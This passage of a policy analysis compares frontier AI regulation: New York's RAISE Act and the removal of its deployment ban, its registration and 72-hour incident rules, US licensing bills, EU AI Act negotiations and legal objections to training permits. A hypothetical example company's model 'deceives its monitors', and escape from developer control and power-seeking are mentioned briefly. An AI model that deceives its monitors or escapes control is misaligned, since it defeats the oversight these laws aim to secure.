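New York copied most of SB 53 but added a condition that California lacks. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Neither California nor the EU requires a filing before a training run can start. New York's statement describes the company, however, not individual training runs, and is a much weaker requirement than the ban on deploying dangerous models that the legislature first passed.

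### The ban in the June 2025 bill

The bill that the legislature passed on 12 June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the National Law Review. The New York State Senate's text of the bill limited critical harm to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage, and that a developer's use, storage or release of a model had caused or materially enabled. The disaster also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

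This ban, like the one in SB 1047's final text, did not cover training. The developer had to write a safety protocol and describe in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk. It also made the first judgement of that risk, and no official had to approve the test results. According to the New York State Senate's page for the bill, the tests had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk.

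If the attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgement, the state could sue. The law firm Willkie (2025) put the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and noted that the attorney general could also seek an injunction. A court could therefore have ordered a company to hold back a model before anyone was hurt, if the attorney general had learned of the danger in time.

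The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the attorney general's power, since he or she would have had to persuade a judge. But the "unreasonable" standard does leave a lot of room for argument. Courts have many decided cases to guide them when they apply similar standards to doctors and car makers, but none about frontier models.

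The June bill also covered different companies. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it counted some distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in computing power to produce. A start-up that had spent enough would have been a large developer even with no sales. Under the final law, it isn't one until its yearly revenue passes $500 million.

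### How the ban disappeared

A governor of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it, an arrangement known as a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this tool actively, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations on the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with a near copy of SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, could not accept that, and the talks seemed to stall for a time. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to a rewrite.

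In her approval memorandum, the governor gives only a general reason, objecting that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the rest of the memorandum, in which she calls the agreed changes "clarifications" and lists several, including standardised safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. She never mentions the ban on deployment in these quotations.

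Her complaint about specificity could apply to the words "unreasonable risk". However, the California text she proposed instead is specific only about what a company must write down. It sets no standard for acceptable risk, so the change removed the vague rule without supplying a precise one. The legislature could have defined "unreasonable risk" or told the new office to define it.

The evidence therefore suggests that the governor asked for the change, although she does not appear to have argued publicly against the ban itself. Berman and Oberfield write that technology companies pressed her hard to soften the bill, but neither they nor City & State name a company that asked for this deletion. No company needed to ask for it, because SB 53 had no such ban and adopting its wording removed the ban from New York's bill.

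The sponsors presented the result as a victory. In their joint statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they complained of "ferocious opposition" from lobbyists and investors. They listed the ways the New York law went further than California's but did not mention the removal of the ban. Bores told City & State that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes introduced the amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

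The amendment, bill S8828, removed the ban (New York State Senate, 2026). It repeals the entire article that the June bill had created and replaces it with a new one. Nothing in the new article prohibits a company from deploying a model because it is dangerous, and the terms "unreasonable risk" and "critical harm" no longer appear. City & State reported that developers would instead have to include a warning in their safety plans, but the final text contains no such duty. The nearest equivalent is the summary of risk assessments required at release, which California also requires.

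The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. Read literally, the June text therefore banned the deployment of dangerous frontier models in New York for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone tried to use the ban.

In some respects the new definitions are broader than the old ones. The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment also dropped language requiring that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. But the definition now has less effect. A related definition in the June bill determined which models a company could not deploy, while the new one mostly determines what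 a company has to write about and report.

### What the disclosure statement contains

Section 1428 of the final law creates the registration duty. A large frontier developer must file its statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The statement has to give

- the company's name and every other name it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its offices in New York;
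- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact with questions about the law.

The ownership rules are the most intrusive part, at least for private companies, which must list everyone who holds 5 per cent or more or has held that much in the past five years. Publicly traded companies must list only owners of 50 per cent or more, and many have none.

A statement lasts two years. The company must renew it sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or if the information in the statement changes materially. Suppose the example company is privately held and sells a 6 per cent stake to a new investor in May 2027. It would probably have to file again, because its list of owners would be out of date. It would not have to file again if it decided that month to double the size of its training run, because the statement doesn't have to include the size of a run.

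The Act sets no fixed fee. The department divides the cost of administering the Act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If administering it cost $6 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $600,000. If the department instead divided the bill in proportion to revenue, the largest companies would pay most of it.

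A company that operates without a current statement, or files false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can impose it without going to court, after giving notice and holding a hearing, and can also collect any unpaid share of the costs. These sums are small for the companies concerned. If the example company trained its model for all 100 days without registering, it would owe $100,000 in daily penalties, which is less than the cost of running its 70,000 chips for one hour ($140,000 at $2 per chip-hour).

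The attorney general might be able to seek larger penalties under a separate section, which applies when a company fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. The state could argue that filing a statement is a way of transmitting it. Publicity may also encourage companies to file, since the office has to publish a list of those that have.

### Why this is registration and not a permit

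Section 1428 opens like a licensing law: "No large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement. The federal rule on building reactors has the same structure.

A utility needs a decision from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to meet the condition, while a developer in New York only needs to file its own form and pay its share. The section contains no criteria for approving a statement and no power to reject, suspend or revoke one. It also sets no period for the office to respond, so a company that files a complete statement in the evening can start training the next morning.

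The office controls the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could treat an incomplete filing as no filing. A company that had not paid its share of the costs would also be in breach. The company can fix either problem by completing the form or paying the bill. But the office could not reject a complete statement because it distrusted the company's safety record or feared what the next model might do.

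Registration also applies to the company, not to a particular model. One statement covers every frontier model the company trains while the statement is current. The listed items do not include a model's name, compute, start date or intended capabilities. The statement gives the office someone to contact, which would be useful after an accident, but does not alert it to a new model.

The duty to register may not apply before training. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York. A developer with all its chips and engineers in Texas could argue that it needn't register until it offers the model to New Yorkers, which would make registration a condition of release. But a company whose New York staff help design or supervise training would be developing the model partly in the state, and should register before training begins. The word "operate"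 probably also covers a company whose New York staff use a finished model before its release.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for urgent cases.

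The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it was connected with the company's internal use of a model. The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

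The second trigger matters more than the shorter deadline because it starts the reporting period once the facts would convince a reasonable person. Otherwise, a company could postpone its report by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion. Officials would still have to find out afterwards what the company knew and when.

New York took the definition from California, so its law has the same gaps, including the theft of a model's weights when nobody gets hurt. According to Willkie, the June bill also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could well have met that test, and so could the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which California found to be below its own threshold.

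California and New York also differ on the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. A developer that wants to submit them on its own schedule only has to inform the state under California's law, but needs the office's agreement under New York's. This approval of reporting dates is one of the few points in the Act where a company needs an official's consent.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover the same kinds of violation as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. For the example company, $3 million is 0.15 per cent of yearly revenue, and the June bill's $30 million would have been 1.5 per cent.

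Unlike the June bill, the Act does not mention injunctions in its penalty section. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could look to those laws for grounds to ask a court to stop a company, as California's attorney general did after the Hugging Face breach.

### What the office could add by rule

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing follow-up information after an incident or sending safety frameworks to the office. According to the New York State Senate's text, this list is not exhaustive.

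A rule requiring notice of each large training run would probably fit, because the planned compute and start date are information, and a duty to send them to the office is a reporting requirement. Officials might not even need section 1429, since they decide what the disclosure statement contains, and a company must renew its statement when the information changes materially. If the statement had to list the size of every planned run above 10^26 FLOP, each new run would be a material change that the company would have to report. New York could then obtain roughly what the European Commission receives under Article 52, without a new law.

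A company could contest such a rule on two grounds. First, every item listed in section 1428 concerns the company's identity, so a court might read "all the information required by the office" as covering only information of that kind. Second, section 1429 gives permission to "consider" a requirement, which is not clearly permission to impose one. The second argument seems weak to the extent that it would leave the sentence with almost no effect. The first is more serious, but the legislature called in its findings for "timely and accurate information" about frontier developers, and advance notice of a run serves that purpose.

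A standstill would be much harder to justify. The office could perhaps require companies to file a notice some weeks before training, as part of the "manner" of filing. But a standstill also needs a power to object, and the Act contains neither that power nor a standard for using it. A rule letting officials halt a training run would go beyond reporting and publication. It would also impose by regulation a stronger restriction than the deployment ban the legislature had just repealed.

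Legislators seem to read the Act the same way. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in late October would authorise the office to limit the computing power developers use for training. Its sponsors would have little need for a new law if the office could already do this by rule.

### The example company in New York

Suppose the example company has an office in Manhattan whose engineers work on the training run. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the company's compute plan is one day old. Unless an earlier model brought it under the Act, the company has no duties yet. It files its disclosure statement on 15 February, pays its share and begins the training run on 1 March.

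| Date | Event | What New York receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect | Nothing, unless an earlier model made the company a large frontier developer |
| 15 February | The company registers | Names, addresses, owners and contacts |
| 1 March | Training starts | Nothing about the run |
| 13 April | 72 hours after the company discovers that the model has deceived its monitors in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | An incident report, if this happens |
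| June to September | Engineers use the finished model | A confidential summary of risks, on a schedule the office accepts |
| 1 September | The company releases the model | A transparency report, which the company publishes |
| 15 February 2029 | The statement expires | A renewed statement, if nothing has required one earlier |

If the company forgot to register, the run would be unlawful from its first day, whereas a late notice in the EU would not have that effect. In practice, the penalty would still be $1,000 a day. If the company registered on time, no official would have grounds under the Act to delay the 1 March start.

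Without the Manhattan engineers or any other work in New York, the company could argue that it had until 1 September to register. The April incident might then go unreported in New York too, because the Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

### Preparations in late 2026

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act was to take effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies the hire as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (WRFA, 2026) reports that staff from the Department of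 Financial Services were already working on the Act and that more people would join the office.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and companies that the Act already covers have until 1 January to register, EconoTimes reports. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) notes that the unit will also work on consumer privacy, online scams and several other state AI laws.

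No draft rules had appeared by early December. Companies could register, but nobody outside the department knew whether it planned to ask for more than the statute lists. The office may wait for the first filings and incident reports before it decides. It must publish an annual report, with any changes it recommends to the Act, from 1 January 2028, four months after the example company's release.

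Hochul has signalled that she may not wait that long. In September she raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", and on 24 November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address, according to Wilson (2026), *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*.

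## Proposals for government approval that did not become law

Legislators in Washington and Brussels have hardly ever had a chance to vote on requiring government approval before training a frontier model, and they have not voted down such a requirement. The American proposals were a suggestion at a hearing, an outline and a series of bills, most of which would have controlled release rather than training. In the EU, none of the official negotiating positions required approval before training. Early versions of California's SB 1047 restricted training but left the decision to the developer.

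### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take a licence away. His opening remarks mentioned both the development and the release of models, so the licensing requirement could have covered training. He gave no figure for the threshold.

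The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, took up the idea in a framework they published in September 2023. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

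The framework had no compute threshold and did not specify whether a company needed a licence before its first training run. Because the body would license companies rather than individual training runs, a licensed developer could presumably have started a run of any size without asking again. The senators had written only an outline, so the Senate had no bill to vote on.

Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

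### Two bills about release

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a much more detailed proposal in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an office in the Commerce Department with the power to prohibit a model's deployment. The bill covered models that were available to American users, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology, nuclear development or hacking.

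A company would have run an evaluation that the office had designed and sent in the results. The office would then have judged whether the model's safeguards were sufficient against a "baseline risk", meaning how well someone could create a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. The official in charge could prohibit deployment if the model posed national security risks of these kinds that the company had not sufficiently reduced. The office could not require evaluations for other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

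The office had 90 days to complete a review, counting from the day it accepted the company's notice, and five more to announce the result. If the example company had spent most of June 2027 on the evaluation and the office had accepted its notice on 1 July, the review could have lasted until 28 September. The company might not have learned of a ban until 3 October, a month after its planned release. It could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary, either of which could have taken another 90 days.

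The bill's review process was closer to a standstill than to a permission requirement. The office could have chosen not to review a model, and it could have imposed a ban only by making a finding and telling the company in time. The bill would also have set standards for reducing risks during training, but the office would not have decided whether a training run could start. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed in committee.

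Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill is a retreat from the licence they had proposed two years earlier. Developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. No one could deploy such a system without meeting these requirements.

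However, under the bill, a company could release a model that did badly on every test. The department would give the company a report on the risks it found. The department also could not delay a release by working slowly, because a company complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for.

The duty to take part might begin at training, since the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. But the prohibition applies only to deployment outside the company.

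A company that refuses to take part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to register. After a year it would owe at least $365 million, more than the $336 million that the example company's computing power might cost.

The bill leaves the decision on licensing to a later Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including certification and licensing requirements, and the programme would have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The bill's sponsors evidently wanted test results before deciding what officials should be able to refuse to approve.

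A year later, the two senators were still waiting for a vote. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported in mid-September that they were pressing the leadership to hold one, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the November election.

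### The bills of 2026

Only one proposal from 2026 would clearly have made it illegal to train an advanced model before the government was ready. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled the bill three weeks later.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which includes AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and processes for reviewing models. Individuals who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

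The rules after the pause are less clear. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. On this description, they might need permission only for release, since a duty to submit a plan does not necessarily include a duty to wait for an answer. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as requiring permits for the work itself if the AI is "advanced", with the head of the new department free to define the term and move the threshold.

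The bill's prospects are uncertain even with a Democratic majority about to take over in Congress. Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will support it, and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, less than two months before the example company begins training.

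Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating an AI bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported the talks on 11 September. Under the terms described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and the government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court.

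The negotiators had not settled how strong that power would be. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a milder version, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, so companies might have swapped their duties in California and New York for a federal check, and nobody outside the talks could judge how strong that check would be. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a bill as early as mid-September, but Stan found no published text on the 14th.

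Two other bills from July would let officials stop a model in an emergency. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is federal oversight of both development and deployment. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the other bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

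An emergency power puts the burden of proof on the government, because the company may continue until an official has evidence against it. Still, the FRONTIER Act would cover more of training than the two Senate bills, which concern release. If the example company's half-trained model began deceiving its monitors in April, the secretary might be able to halt the run. The secretary probably could not act on 28 February, because there would not yet be a model that could present an imminent risk.

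| Proposal | What triggers it | Who would decide | Training or release? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's suggestion, May 2023 | Scale of capabilities, with no figure | A new agency | Both | Senate testimony |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Company licence; timing unclear | An outline |
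| Romney bill, December 2024 | 10^26 operations, plus type of model | A Commerce Department office | Release | Lapsed in committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests, with no power to fail a model | Release | Referred to committee; sponsors still seeking a vote a year later |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Most advanced capabilities | The federal government, subject to the courts | Release | No text by mid-September |
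| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | "Advanced" AI, as the new department defines it | A new department | Pause on development, then approval at least for release | Introduced |

Even campaigners for stricter rules did not make a training permit their central demand. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute, sent Senate leaders what they called the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. The groups may still support permits, since the letter lists only a minimum, but it suggests they thought standards and audits were more likely to become law.

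CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that among state bills on frontier models, the heaviest approaches "failed to gain traction" while more moderate ones became law. That phrase also describes what happened in Congress better than "rejected" does. A bill may never get a vote because it has too little support or because its supporters don't control the calendar, and the record doesn't show how many senators would have voted for a licence.

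### The EU negotiations of 2023

The European Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted on 14 June 2023, covered all "foundation models", with no compute threshold. Before putting a model on the market, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. The duty to deal with risks applied before and throughout development, including training, but providers would have judged their own compliance and only had to register in time for release.

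Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments. Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, worked on a compromise with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper in November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, which are short accounts of what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself, much as Newsom did in his veto message a year later.

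The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It placed some binding duties on providers of all general-purpose models and more on providers of the most capable ones, with a code of practice to fill in the details. Parliament approved the final text, including the duty to notify the Commission, in March 2024.

None of the three institutions had formally proposed approval before training. The Commission's original draft of 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the Council's position of December 2022 mainly covered their use in high-risk systems. Leaked drafts from the closed talks dealt with outside testing and audits of the strongest models rather than permits to train. Someone may have raised the idea in private, but the public dispute was about whether models should face binding rules at all. France, Germany and Italy were therefore resisting duties much weaker than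 a licence, and they lost most of that argument.

### Outside approval of high-risk systems

The same Act requires approval for some high-risk AI systems before sale, so EU legislators did not object to approval in principle. This approval comes from "notified bodies", which are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has authorised to check products.

AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks, which often involve a notified body. Systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, the provider assesses its own system.

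Where the Act requires a notified body's certificate, a provider can't lawfully sell the system in the EU without one. The notified body can't prevent the system from being trained in the first place, but if it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

An assessor can check a biometric system against its stated purpose and a list of legal requirements. Article 55 gives no comparable list for models with systemic risk, and the Act does not require outside certification for them. A company could need approval to sell a face-recognition system for office doors but not to release the most capable model in the world. The approvals will also not be required for some time, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

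### From notice to preapproval

In September 2024, before the EU duty applied, Belfield proposed a staged path from notice to a permit. The first stage is notifying the government of each planned frontier run.

At the second stage, the regulator requires a risk assessment before the run. The company might submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators prepare for nuclear power plants. The case would probably contain evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of the company's security and a plan for testing the model. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or third-party auditors could do the assessment themselves.

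The last stage is preapproval, which Belfield compares with the approvals that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The training run should not go ahead unless the regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough.

Article 52 of the AI Act falls just short of the first stage because it lets some providers give notice after training has begun. Each further step requires more clauses.

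| Stage | Clauses the EU would have to add | Effect on the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before every run | A deadline before the start of pre-training; the planned start date in the notice | It must file before 1 March, however late it fixed its plan |
| Required risk assessment | A duty to file a safety case; minimum contents; a ban on starting until the case is on file; a reviewer | It must finish the safety case by 28 February, but needs nobody's agreement |
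| Preapproval | A ban on starting without a favourable decision; a deciding body; a standard for the decision; a time limit; a right of appeal | It must wait for the answer |

The first stage would require little more than changing the deadline and adding a line to the form. The second would be harder, because companies would have to write a safety case when they have only forecasts to put in it. Signatories of the Code of Practice already write a general safety framework within weeks of notifying, but their report on the particular model isn't due until release. A safety case would require part of that report earlier.

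The hardest clause of a preapproval law to write would be the standard for refusing a run. The Commission could refuse one only if the law specified what level of risk was too high, and Article 55 sets no such limit. The law would also have to specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the result would be a standstill, a step that Belfield's path skips. With a 90-day limit and a filing on 14 January, the company might wait until 14 April, 44 days after its planned start. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 70,000 chips idle for those 44 days would cost it about $148 million.

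To require a permit for training, the EU would have to amend Article 52 and also override the Act's exemption for development before release. Even then, the Commission would have no means of stopping a training run in Texas. The EU could perhaps make approval before training a condition of selling the model in the EU later. That would be a strong incentive, but only for companies that need European customers.

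Belfield proposes enforcement through hardware. Governments could let companies accumulate the newest AI chips only if they submit to oversight, and could halt any run that a company had not notified them of. Auditors might find such runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with undeclared work. The design would also tighten security at the companies and require a separate approval before release. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, go further and propose chips that could refuse to run a computation above a set size without a valid licence.

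## Reasons for stopping short of permission, and how well they hold

No legislature has voted on requiring a permit for training, so the arguments against permits come from hearings, letters, a veto message and outside analysis. Some of these arguments apply only to permits required before training, while others apply equally to permits required before release, or even to the notification requirements that became law.

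### Judging a model that does not exist yet

An official who had to approve the example company's run on 28 February 2027 would be judging abilities that nobody had observed. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this problem when it called SB 1047's exemption a catch-22. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, says that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system stays within it. The official would therefore have no measurable standard for approving the run, even with a perfect forecast of those abilities.

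Developers can forecast some aspects of a model's performance well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems, but said some abilities were still hard to predict. An official could expect a decent estimate of a model's average performance, but a poor estimate of whether it could help someone make a virus more contagious.

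Regulators in other industries issue permits under similar uncertainty. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a construction permit, there is no reactor to test, so it examines the design, the site and the applicant. The FDA lets a company start a drug's first human trial before anyone knows what the drug does to people. Mark and Scher use both agencies as models for AI approval. They take from reactor licensing the idea that accident prevention should be a condition of the licence. For AI, this could mean keeping the training machines off the internet and preventing anyone from copying the model's weights off them.

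These comparisons make AI seem somewhat more predictable than it is. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will behave, and a drug company has usually tested its drug on animals. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is to test a smaller model, which may lack the larger model's dangerous abilities.

Even so, an official could learn a lot before 1 March without forecasting the model's abilities. The example company could show who has access to the weights, how it would shut the run down, when it would test the half-trained model, and which results would make it stop. SB 1047 would have required much of this before training. A permit requirement would also have let an official refuse a company whose security was poor.

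A permit could also come in stages. The company might get permission to train up to 10^26 FLOP, which it reaches on 3 April, and need a second decision to continue. By then officials would have a model to test. If training stopped for a week while they studied the results, 70,000 chips would sit idle, costing the company about $24 million at $2 per chip per hour. Testing a saved copy while training continued could avoid most of that cost.

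The knowledge objection is therefore strong mainly against permits that depend on predicted abilities. It has little force against permits that depend on precautions, or against permits required before release, when officials can test the finished model. Officials would still need a pass mark for those tests, and the Romney bill proposed setting one by comparing the risk with what people could do without the model.

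If a half-trained model is too poorly understood for an official to judge, the company can't judge it reliably either. The objection would therefore also count against the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to continue development only if they find the systemic risk acceptable.

### Free speech and the power to license

In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive court challenges. Mark and Scher examined the likely ones in September 2025 and concluded that requiring approval for AI models could be constitutional if Congress wrote the law carefully.

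The First Amendment bars laws that abridge free speech, and software can count as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a district court agreed that the code expressed ideas. By Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and isn't normally read by people. They infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not weights, because people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. Text that someone produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech.

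If some of what these laws regulate is speech, requiring a licence may be a "prior restraint", meaning the government blocks speech before it takes place. Courts almost never allow an outright ban on publication. To get one, the government has to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research as secret would have to meet that test.

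They put licensing in a more lenient category. Courts can accept it if the law has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If the rule is neutral about what anyone says, courts don't require even these.

How strictly a court would review the licensing tests depends on what they measure. A court could treat tests of conduct, such as whether a model seeks power, as content-neutral, and the government would then only have to show that they are substantially related to an important interest. Tests for particular text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, might be considered content-based, in which case the government would have to prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom manages.

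Mark and Scher think a licence could pass even this stricter review. They rely mainly on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was planning an imminent attack. A future harm can therefore justify a restriction. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. Lower courts have also upheld controls on software, including files for printing guns, because of what the software does.

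This reading is plausible, but much of it rests on lower-court decisions. As Mark and Scher acknowledge, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech.

Mark and Scher's reasoning arguably supports a training permit better than the release permit they mostly discuss. Releasing a model gives the public something that may be speech, whereas training one in a closed data centre communicates nothing to anyone. A training permit also wouldn't stop the company's engineers from publishing their algorithms. A total halt is more open to legal challenge. Mark and Scher warn that moratoriums on development come close to the kind of restraint courts almost never allow, which is a problem for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

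The four safeguards would also require the regulator to justify a refusal quickly, whereas in Belfield's preapproval stage the company has to satisfy the regulator that the risks are low enough. A permit law with these safeguards starts to resemble the FDA's thirty-day standstill.

Free speech can't explain why legislators preferred disclosure, because compulsory disclosure also raises First Amendment problems. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that part of a California law probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Newsom also did not mention free speech in his veto message.

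### What agencies can do without Congress

Even if an AI licensing requirement were constitutional, it would still need a new statute. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance, and whether to license AI would surely be such a question.

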